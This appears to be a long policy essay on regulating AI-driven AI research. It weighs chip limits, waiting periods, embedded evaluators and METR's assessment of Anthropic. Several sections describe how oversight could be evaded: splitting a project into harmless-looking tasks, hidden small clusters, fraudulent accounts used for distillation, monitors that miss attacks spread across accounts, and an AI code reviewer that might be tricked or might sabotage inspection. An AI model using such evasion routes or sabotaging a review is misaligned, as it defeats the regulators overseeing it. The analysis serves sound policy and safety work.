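All three measures would have been easier to introduce some years ago. Judging by METR's figure for Anthropic, models that help substantially with AI research already exist, and no agreement can recall weights that developers have published. Some published models would also run on an unregistered cluster. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about half of the 1,280 gigabytes of memory that the MIRI draft would allow such a cluster. DeepSeek-V3 is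 much less capable at research than today's best models, but any stronger model of similar size would also fit if its weights became public. Limits on models can therefore restrict future systems more effectively than existing ones.

### How little computing an experiment can need

If new training methods required thousands of chips to develop, the difficulty of finding small clusters wouldn't matter much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), by Peter Barnett, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, examines whether they do. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in two openly published models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They include the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and the 2022 "Chinchilla" experiments, which showed how to balance model size against the amount of training data. For each innovation, he added up the operations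 in all the experiments reported in the original paper and estimated the speed of the hardware used. He then calculated how many of the 36 could have been developed under various limits.

About half of the innovations would have been possible under a limit equal to the computing used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, which Scher puts at around 10²¹ operations. About half would also have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. The two groups only partly overlap, because some methods for coordinating many chips take few operations to test but still require many chips. Barnett's appendix gives a hardware figure for 23 innovations. Only ten or eleven of these would have met both limits, but that is still a lot of useful research for a machine small enough to fit in a cupboard.

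The table converts some of these quantities into time, using the drafters' assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50 percent utilisation. With 16-bit numbers and 40 percent utilisation, every time in the table would be two and a half times as long.

| Work | Operations | On 8 H100s | On 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in the original transformer paper | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| Limit that half of Barnett's innovations would meet | 10²¹ | 1.5 days | 18 hours |
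| Training run that needs approval under the MIRI draft | 10²² | 15 days | 7 days |
| Settings sweep in the invented project (400 runs) | 2 × 10²² | 29 days | 15 days |
| Chinchilla experiments | 1.05 × 10²³ | 5 months | 11 weeks |
| Training run that the MIRI draft prohibits | 10²⁴ | 4 years | 2 years |

A research project of 10²¹ operations thus uses a tenth of the computing that would require approval and a thousandth of the amount the draft prohibits. Eight chips are half the number an owner would have to register. Larger projects can also stay below the training limits, because the limits apply to each run separately unless inspectors add the runs up, while Barnett's totals cover every run in a paper.

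Barnett concludes that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that governments would need to add other measures, such as laws. But the trend he found is more encouraging for supporters of input controls. Excluding innovations that took almost no operations, the computing used per innovation grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 used at least 6.6 × 10²² operations, enough to occupy 16 chips for at least seven weeks. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ operations and around 1,000 H100s, a cluster large enough that finding it is at least possible.

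Relying on this trend would be risky, because Barnett measured how much computing researchers used when they had plenty of it, and they might have managed with less. DeepSeek had restricted access to the best American chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the company reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train DeepSeek-V3, while Meta used 30.8 million for a Llama model that performed no better. Some people doubt DeepSeek's number. Even if it is right and scarcity made the company more efficient, a model like this is still out of reach for a small cluster, because 16 such chips would take 20 years to train it.

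Barnett's figures may also be too low. They leave out failed experiments and later checks that a method still helps in a larger model. And they cover only pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, in models whose developers publish their methods. Nobody outside the leading American companies knows whether those companies' unpublished innovations took more.

### Whether small experiments are enough

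A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and vice versa. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern language model one at a time and measured how much more computing it then needed to perform equally well. Most improvements made less than a twofold difference, and together all those tested made less than a tenfold difference.

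Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains by varying the size of the models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with scale. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing to reach an easy performance target and one twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. When they extended this pattern to the larger training runs of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers made training about 350 times more efficient. The Chinchilla method made it another 3.7 times more efficient. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

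This suggests that a cap on computing would slow the search for better methods as well as their use, since researchers with few chips might discard ideas that only help in large models, or waste months on ideas that only work in small ones. But the figure of 350 is a long extrapolation, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, less than a ten-thousandth of DeepSeek-V3's total. The reconstruction also accounts for a gain of 3,360 rather than 22,000, and stops in 2023, before developers began to spend heavily on training models to reason.

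Barnett's catalogue is a useful check because it includes both of the changes that depended on scale. The Chinchilla experiments would have taken 11 weeks on the largest unregistered cluster. The transformer, by far the more valuable of the two, would have taken less than an hour, because its advantage was already clear in small models. Gundlach and colleagues are probably right that limits on computing would hide some discoveries, but those limits would not have hidden the most important one on their list.

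Automated researchers might make better use of scarce chips than humans do. A company with a million of them could choose its experiments more carefully and run fewer of them. In economic terms, labour would then substitute for computing. But if every idea still needs a large test, the two are complements, and the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which of these is true, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at what the companies did as computing became cheaper relative to wages. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, in

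ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant,

where K is the computing a company uses for research, L is its number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of computing, a company uses about σ percent more computing per employee. A σ above 1 means that labour and computing can easily replace each other, and a σ of 0 means that neither is any use without more of the other.

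The first estimate was 2.58, which would weaken the case for chip controls. The second differed only in counting how many experiments near the size of the largest current models a company could afford, rather than its raw computing. Such experiments had become more expensive as the models grew, and the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the second estimate is right, a fixed supply of chips would limit progress no matter how many AI researchers were at work.

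There is too little data to tell which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio taken from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still describes the evidence as mixed and says it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour replaces human labour in research, leaves a full account of computing to future work. A legislature that capped chips today would therefore be guessing how much the cap would slow automated research.

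### The effect on the four routes

Restrictions on chips and models work best against evasion by falsely crediting an AI's work to people, because neither a count of computing operations nor a list of approved models depends on who is credited with the research.

Task splitting becomes harder on registered chips. The literature search and the write-up would barely show up in chip records, but the project needs the sweep to produce a tested recipe, and inspectors could add up the sweep's 400 runs. The company would then have to get the recipe through the code review before using it in a large model.

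An approved list of models stops people from using generic requests to coding agents for AI research only if no model on the list can do that research. But a list that strict would probably take the best coding agents away from ordinary programmers, and few governments would accept that. If capable agents stay on the list, inspectors have to read prompts and code to find out what the agents are doing, which the input controls were meant to avoid.

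The MIRI draft would normally bar sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to states that have not joined, to hinder work there. This would make large training runs in those states much harder, but it would not remove the chips already there, and a company might be able to rent them. It would have little effect on small experiments. Barnett thinks rival states probably already have enough hardware for the kind of research he studied.

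The largest gap is that nobody has to register small clusters, even in member states. Scher calls a cluster of eight H100s "effectively undetectable", meaning that he knows of no method that could reliably find all of them. The sweep in the invented project would take 29 days on such a cluster, whose chips are worth about $250,000. It would take longer if a coding agent ran on the same chips, because the agent and the experiments would have to share computing time. This limits the automated research that one hidden cluster can do, but someone could still run more of them.

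How serious this gap is depends on who does the research. A well-known AI company has registered clusters, staff who might report it, and a commercial reason to use its discoveries in a large model that inspectors will review. Scher also considers secret government projects and rogue academics. A government might use its discoveries in a large hidden data centre, and an academic might publish them, so a review of code on registered chips would catch neither. Making the research illegal would deter some of these people. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, although he calls the figure speculative. That reduction would come from the research ban, so restricting only chips and models would not achieve it.

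Any research that survived would gradually weaken the chip limits, as it would the limits on training size. If the computing needed for training kept falling by two-thirds a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and to less than one after three to provide the same protection. Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction implies a slower gain of about 2.1 times a year, and even that came while developers kept moving to larger training runs, which a halt would prevent. But at that rate, the limit would still have to fall below two chips within three years, and inspectors already expect trouble finding a hundred chips.

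## The case for supervising and slowing developers without a ban

Bans on research and limits on chips both have the weakness that inspectors must find people who carry on in secret. Another approach would leave automated research lawful and closely supervise the companies that do most of it. Those companies would have less reason to hide the work, and governments would see earlier how fast it was moving. Two prominent supporters work for rival AI companies. Amodei, at Anthropic, would add a compulsory delay. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, supports supervision and opposes any ban on using AI to improve AI.

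### Why Amodei and Ball oppose a ban

Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe they can't. He also thinks a sizable number of organisations can now build powerful AI, which makes any halt harder to enforce.

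The point about rivals is stronger against a national ban than against a treaty that also binds China, as the MIRI draft would. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he would keep export controls and would not seek a halt.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that current models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones.

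Ball's argument depends on distinguishing weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input into making more and better versions of itself. Smiths used iron tools to make more iron, railways carried the materials for new railways, and programmers write software with software. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor on its own. Ball thinks this has never happened, and he supports laws around the world to keep humans in control of AI development "not just in name but in actual fact".

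He opposes banning weak recursion, partly because the same capabilities have good and bad uses. An AI that is better at designing chemicals could help make poisons or new materials. He also argues that safety work depends on weak recursion, since AI companies use AI to monitor their agents, secure their systems and study how models work. A ban could take away some of the best tools for making AI safe.

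Ball concedes, however, that weak recursion could bring faster progress over the next year or so than anyone has yet seen, and make the top systems considerably more dangerous. Iron and railways improved far more slowly. If the danger comes from capabilities arriving before safeguards are ready, having a human manager approve every step doesn't remove it.

Ball and Amodei differ on this point. In November, shortly before Amodei published the speed limit, Ball listed outside evaluators, audits, good cybersecurity and public reports of incidents and safety practices. None of these measures delays research, but Amodei's waiting period does, because it stops humans from using a new model even as an assistant. It therefore temporarily restricts weak recursion to prevent strong recursion.

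Ball would allow the whole cheaper-training project at any time if engineers direct the agents, so the company would have no reason to split it up or credit the work to humans. It would have something to hide only if the engineers had stopped directing the work and were approving whatever the agents sent them. Amodei would also allow the project, but not with a model that had just finished training.

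### How the waiting period would work

Suppose a law requires a 60-day wait, and a company finishes training a new frontier model on 1 March. Until 30 April, its researchers may test the model and use it for safety work, but may not use it to make later models more capable. They can still use the previous model for capability work. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own 14-day wait.

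Since research continues during the wait, the company loses much less than 60 days. Let *d* be the length of the wait, *a* the pace of research with the old model and *b* the pace with the new one. By the end of the wait, the researchers are behind by *d*(*b* − *a*) units of work, which they then make up at pace *b*. The time lost is

*d*(*b* − *a*)/*b* = *d*(1 − *a*/*b*).

The table applies this formula to two invented cases. In the first, the old model makes research 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the new model makes it 2 times as fast as it would be without AI. In the second, the old model makes it 2 times as fast and the new model 4 times. Both cases assume that developing the next model takes longer than the wait.

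| Waiting period | Time lost if the pace rises from 1.8 to 2 | Time lost if the pace rises from 2 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 6 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 9 days | 45 days |

The rule thus delays developers only a little after an ordinary improvement and more after a sudden leap, which is when a regulator would most want extra time. But even the longest wait sets them back by only half its length when a new model doubles the pace. This arithmetic makes it easy to believe Gould and Bostock's estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days in total. That is far less than the year or two Amodei hopes to gain. But according to Common Dreams, his outline would also let the government block models that testers find unsafe, and would make companies meet safety thresholds before they advance further.

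A law would have to define "new frontier model". Amodei's proposal covers models with significantly greater capabilities, while Anthropic's own rule covers each model that "advances the frontier", as the broadcaster Channel NewsAsia reported on 30 November. Developers could exploit either phrase by improving their models in small steps. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training in July, August–September and September–October 2026. A company with a similar schedule could claim that no model was significantly better than the one before, even if the third was much better than the model before all three. Drafters could prevent this by requiring each new model to be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period.

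A company could also train a permitted older model further until it was close to the new one, but keep its old name. The law would need to define when an updated model counts as new, preferably based on test results. An inspector could compare the date training ended with the date staff first used the model for research, which should appear in the company's usage logs.

The safety exemption is harder to police. Amodei wants companies to use the delay to make models safer, so a rule that also stopped safety research would defeat the purpose of the delay. But Ball notes that interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and alignment (making models behave as intended) can also improve capabilities. A researcher might honestly describe a study of why a model makes mistakes as safety work, and the results might make the next model better at programming.

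An inspector might become suspicious if safety work suddenly grew during each waiting period, or if its results kept reaching the team that designs the next training run. The second sign isn't proof of evasion, because methods that make a model behave well also belong in its training. A rule could allow any safety research during the wait but delay the use of its results for improving capabilities until the wait ends. An evaluator would then have to track how the results are used, which is easier than judging a researcher's motives.

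Anthropic has also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times, Amodei says the delay freed staff for security work and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in internal systems. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests that safety teams have work waiting. The company had no legal obligation to delay, and it chose a delay less than a quarter as long as the minimum Amodei recommends for everyone.

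### What evaluators and federal requests would add

A waiting period is useful only if someone outside the company can check it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors who would work inside an AI company with nearly the same access as an employee. They would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He cites banking as a precedent, since supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff.

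Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says they will come from several organisations and have access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They are to monitor measures that Anthropic has started to publish: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power among uses.

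An embedded evaluator could notice things that an outside inspector would miss. The five parts of the cheaper-training project look unrelated in a list of computing jobs, but the training team knows why it is waiting for the results. An evaluator who attended planning meetings could learn the reason in an afternoon, and could ask an engineer to explain an experiment she had supposedly designed. But a large company might run thousands of agents, so evaluators would also need reliable records of what those agents do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to its coverage of a three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, found weaknesses in the system that monitors internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems.

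Evaluators whom an AI company admits voluntarily are in a weaker position than bank supervisors, who work for public authorities with legal powers. The company can refuse the evaluators documents or stop inviting them. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, which would help if the law also defined what a company may withhold.

A bill in Congress would give the federal government a smaller role. Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act the month after the Hugging Face breach. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from Whitesides's office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, would track how well AI systems can develop later models by themselves. Tests before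 a model's release would examine this ability directly. Federal evaluators could also ask developers for internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of how much work no human reviewed and how the company made those estimates.

The figure for unreviewed work is the most useful of these because it bears on Ball's distinction. A company whose agents choose, run and interpret experiments without review is moving towards strong recursion. However, the press release describes an authority to request information under testing agreements between companies and the government. It doesn't mention a penalty for refusing, and a company without such an agreement might never receive a request.

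The usefulness of companies' figures would also depend on how companies produced them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. The bill asks for the method along with the estimate, which would at least let federal evaluators find such problems.

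### METR's study of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR looked for better evidence by investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The study began before Anthropic agreed to embedded evaluators and is separate from that programme, but it is the best available example of what outsiders with good access can learn.

According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study. They held around 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, data on computing and headcount, records of AI use, and internal forecasts. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team relied on records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

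METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a checkable result. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. Most but not all of the team agreed with the conclusion.

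The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The result depends on which models METR included and how difficult it assumed the tasks were.

| Measure | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
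| Index scores, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index scores, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times (1.3 or 3 would not be surprising) |

Bot Mutiny's summary gives two possible explanations for the 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate their later improvement, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. A slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

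METR's subjective estimate is that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, so AI is probably responsible for most of the doubling but not all of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing used to train models) was not the cause, and thought that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Brinsa reports that one researcher told METR hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and now try many more of them.

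In informal Slack polls, staff gave a much higher figure, estimating on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted people and made few fully autonomous contributions, although it might soon make more. This fits Ball's description of weak recursion. Ball suspects that human researchers specified most of the "well-specified tasks", following goals set by managers. METR also saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times and has little confidence in this finding.

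The main objection to the study is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up. This concern is reasonable, but it would not prevent Anthropic from showing the evidence to a government agency in confidence.

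Bot Mutiny reports that halfway through the study, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. METR had reached no conclusion by then, so nothing suggests that the company was hiding a bad result. But a regulator would need this kind of check to enforce the safety exemption in Amodei's waiting period, and even the company most in favour of the waiting period didn't complete it.

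Others question how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Ball accepts that training compute doesn't explain it, but notes that coding agents run on inference compute, which every leading company has greatly expanded. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a similar point about the chips that companies use for research. He uses a model in which

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45,

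where *L* is research labour, human or AI, and *C* is computing for research. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more chips for their experiments. Suppose labour and computing both double. Progress then doubles, but labour accounts for only 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and some of that labour may come from new employees. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share is below half once the growth in computing is counted.

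His estimate depends on the assumption that Anthropic's research computing grew in step with the help from AI. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of exactly 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates. And if Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the gain indirectly. The disagreement still matters for policy, because the more progress depends on research computing, the more a limit on chips would slow it.

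### Whether a speed-up could reveal hidden research

METR's method suggests another way to detect violations. If a company's models improve much faster than its declared staff and chips can explain, the company may be using more AI than it admits. An inspector could notice this without finding the hidden research.

Tadepalli's formula shows how this might work. Suppose a company declares that it has 20 percent more research staff and 50 percent more research computing than before, and that it hasn't increased its use of AI. The formula predicts progress at 1.33 times the old pace. If the measured pace is twice the old one, the company would need about 2.1 times the labour it declared, and an inspector could reasonably ask where the rest came from.

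The answer is much less clear when the inspector allows for measurement error. If the true pace could be anywhere from 1.5 to 2.8, as in METR's confidence interval, the company might have between 1.25 and 3.9 times its declared labour. The low end could reflect a few talented recruits, while the high end would suggest a large hidden programme. Different exponents in the formula would change both numbers. METR spent 11 weeks inside a cooperative company and still could not say with confidence how much AI had contributed, so a regulator facing a secretive one would probably do worse.

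A small project would be almost impossible to detect. If the project to make training more efficient saves 15 percent of the computation, it provides about one-seventh of the efficiency gain that developers normally make in a year. A company that hid the project would appear to improve efficiency at about 1.15 times the normal rate, and that difference is smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

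Outsiders would also need to know about models the company hasn't released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump. Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer internal models. A company with something to hide could withhold its internal models' scores.

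An unexplained speed-up therefore justifies an investigation but is weak evidence of a violation. It would be stronger evidence under a strict ban than under supervision, since models should hardly improve during a halt. Under supervision, AI assistance is lawful and rapid progress is normal, so even a large speed-up may have an innocent explanation.

METR's access was more useful for checking the company's own statements. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below twofold and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. Only someone who had read both versions could have found that discrepancy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July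 models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

### The reply from supporters of a ban

People who want a ban object that a delay would not stop the loop, because each new model would still help to build the next one, only a little later. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, said that nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The arithmetic supports him on the waiting period. Regulators with the power to block unsafe models could stop the loop, but only if they used that power.

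Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, doubt that regulators would know when to intervene. They argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model might become, so a system that approves models one by one could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. Supervision only partly solves this problem. Evaluators may be good at checking whether a company waited 60 days before using a model, but they can't determine from that whether the model was safe to use on day 61.

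Supervision also covers only companies that the government knows about, since evaluators need an office to work in. Amodei's speed limit would apply only to frontier companies, so it would do nothing about a secret government project or a rogue academic with eight chips. A ban would at least deter some of these people, whereas under Amodei's proposal a small laboratory doing the same research would usually break no rules.

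His supporters can answer that the greatest immediate danger comes from the companies with the best models and the most chips, and that these companies are all well known. That argument is persuasive while those companies stay far ahead, but less so if cheaper training methods spread or someone publishes the weights of a model that can do most of the research.

There is also some doubt that Anthropic would support a strong law. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft that would override some state AI laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has promised to make his principles one of his top priorities, so the company's response to an actual bill would resolve this doubt.

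The length of the wait is a harder problem for Amodei. He rejects a halt partly because the United States could lose its lead, which Scher and colleagues put at around six months. A 60-day wait that delays each model by six days does little to reduce that lead or to slow AI. If a longer wait delayed each model by two months, the United States would lose its entire lead after three models unless China slowed down too, and Amodei would then need the kind of international agreement that he considers so difficult to achieve.

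## Can inspectors recognise a research project split into ordinary tasks?

A ban, a limit on chips and a waiting period all depend on someone noticing what a piece of work is for. Courts have tests for treating separate steps as one act, but an investigator first has to find the steps and suspect they are connected. In the project to make training cheaper, the investigator would have to connect a literature search, some low-level code, a settings sweep, a test suite and a write-up.

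People who draft bans mostly expect records and staff to reveal that separate tasks belong to one project. Khanna's planned bill would put independent auditors in every frontier lab and punish developers who disable logging, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*. IANS's *Congressman Ro Khanna seeks US-China AI treaty* reported in September that he believes a treaty against self-improving AI can be "both enforceable and verifiable". Scher sees some reason for optimism because research is difficult enough that researchers write down their ideas and experiments, which often leaves a paper trail.

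Sceptics reply that a paper trail is useful only to someone who can read all of it. Each observer may see only one harmless part, and the usual safety monitors check each conversation separately. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who split their operation into small, innocent-looking requests.

### What each observer sees

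Four parties could notice something about the cheaper-training project.

| Observer | What it sees | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests to its coding agents, the code they write and the results they read | Work done with other companies' models, or without AI |
| Cloud company | 400 short jobs, with their timing, power use and memory use | The prompts, the code and the reason for the jobs |
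| Employer | All five parts, the plan and the people involved | Very little, if its managers ask |
| Inspector | Whatever the others record and hand over, plus answers in interviews | Anything missing from the records |

The model provider can learn more than the sceptics suggest, because it can compare accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on Claude's answers. It describes a prompt that "may seem benign on its own" but formed a clear pattern when variations arrived tens of thousands of times. Anthropic says it traced the accounts to particular companies with high confidence and now shares warning signs with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities.

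That is good evidence that a provider can link separate requests, but the three campaigns were unusually large and repetitive, involving more than 16 million exchanges. A research project might need a few hundred agent sessions, each on a different problem, and would leave much less repetition to find. Anthropic also cannot know how many campaigns it missed.

A cloud company may be able to tell from the behaviour of its chips that a job is training, but not whether the customer is looking for a cheaper way to train language models. If the cloud company and the AI provider compared records, they might notice that an agent wrote training code shortly before 400 jobs started. A law could require them to compare records when an inspector asked, though the inspector would need a reason to look at that customer.

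A frontier company runs its own models, employs the researchers and controls many of the chips they use, so it holds a nearly complete record of the project. An inspector's main problem is getting an honest copy. When a small firm rents its agents and chips, the agent provider and the cloud company have no reason to lie, but neither has the whole record. The sceptics' argument is therefore much stronger for small firms than for frontier companies, which worry legislators most.

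Inspectors can also ask where the results went. Five engineers might each truthfully describe a harmless task, but if all five sent their results to the team designing the next training run, the inspectors would have reason to ask that team how it used them. One engineer sending results there proves little, since a test suite would normally go to that team anyway. But it would be hard to explain all five, together with the sweep and the write-up, as routine maintenance.

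### Reviewing code, prompts and plans

No human could read everything a large AI company produces. Scher therefore suggests having an AI system screen all research and production code at high-risk organisations, and possibly experiment logs and research documents too. The system would tell inspectors only about possible violations, so they wouldn't see the company's other secrets. In the example, it could compare the sweep's logs with the write-up. It could catch the project before anyone used the recipe in a large model, whereas a review of large training runs could catch it only after someone had started to do so.

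Scher worries about whether outsiders could trust the process. They would have to confirm that the review happens every time it should, and that the AI reviewer is competent, can't be tricked and isn't trying to sabotage the inspection. Companies already use AI to review code, but mostly to find bugs and security flaws. Finding a split project would require comparing the work of several teams over months, which is a different skill from checking one piece of code.

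A less intrusive option is to make companies keep records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and produce them on request. Scher expects companies to accept this more readily than full-time auditors, but considers it weaker evidence. Keeping the company's code in a cryptographically signed ledger would make it hard to rewrite the history before an audit, but wouldn't show whether the company had entered everything. Inspectors could compare the records with things the company can't easily hide, such as the products it releases.

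Monitoring inference content goes further, because it covers what people ask AI models to do. Classifiers, which are programs that sort material into categories, would examine prompts, answers and the tools that agents use, and flag possible restricted research. Many AI companies already use classifiers to detect other prohibited uses. Scher thinks that extending them to AI research would be fairly easy, but that proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring covers everything would be hard.

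Someone might also disguise the work, or do it on chips that nobody monitors. Inference needs relatively few chips, so Scher believes this method could give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters. That would be hard to achieve under the MIRI draft, which would leave small clusters unregistered, including some that could run a capable model.

Under a registration scheme, a company would describe its research plans to the authorities before starting work. Scher sees this mainly as a way to prevent accidental violations, but it would also leave companies with fewer excuses. If a company carried out restricted research, either the authorities had wrongly approved its plan or the company had bypassed registration, which would itself be a flagrant violation. Ethics boards and drug regulators already review medical studies in advance. Their reviews are slow, but Scher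 hopes automation could make reviews of AI research much faster.

The limit he gives is that nobody can reliably predict what a piece of research will lead to. For split projects, it is also unclear what counts as one plan. The company could accurately register the sweep as tuning and the test suite as quality control. A better form would require the company to state who will use the results and which other work they depend on. Inspectors could then check the answers against the logs, and a false answer would be much easier to prove than a hidden purpose.

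Coding agents complicate advance registration because they may choose each experiment only after seeing the last result, so a company can't list every experiment beforehand. It could instead register the goal it gives the agents and the computing power they are allowed to use, then log what they do. But the authorities would then be approving a fairly general description, which is the kind a split project can most easily satisfy.

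### Why most flags would be wrong

Hidden research projects are likely to be rare, so even an accurate classifier would probably raise mostly false alarms. Suppose coding agents carry out one million sessions, and 100 of them belong to a hidden project. A classifier that catches 90 percent of the project's sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others would flag 90 sessions from the project and 9,999 unrelated ones.

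| | Sessions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden project | 100 | 90 |
| Everything else | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 flags (0.9 percent) are correct. At 15 minutes per flag, one person would need about 2,500 hours to check them all, well over a year of full-time work. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one innocent session in 11,000.

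These rates are invented, and real ones may be worse. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that an ordinary monitor caught essentially all cyberattacks within a single conversation, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent per session. At that rate, the example's million sessions would produce about 50,000 false flags. Attacks divided among several accounts were much harder to catch. In simulated traffic, a monitor that compares conversations across accounts caught them about 30 percent earlier than the ordinary monitor, but this advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The tests used at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, compared with almost 10,000 in the example.

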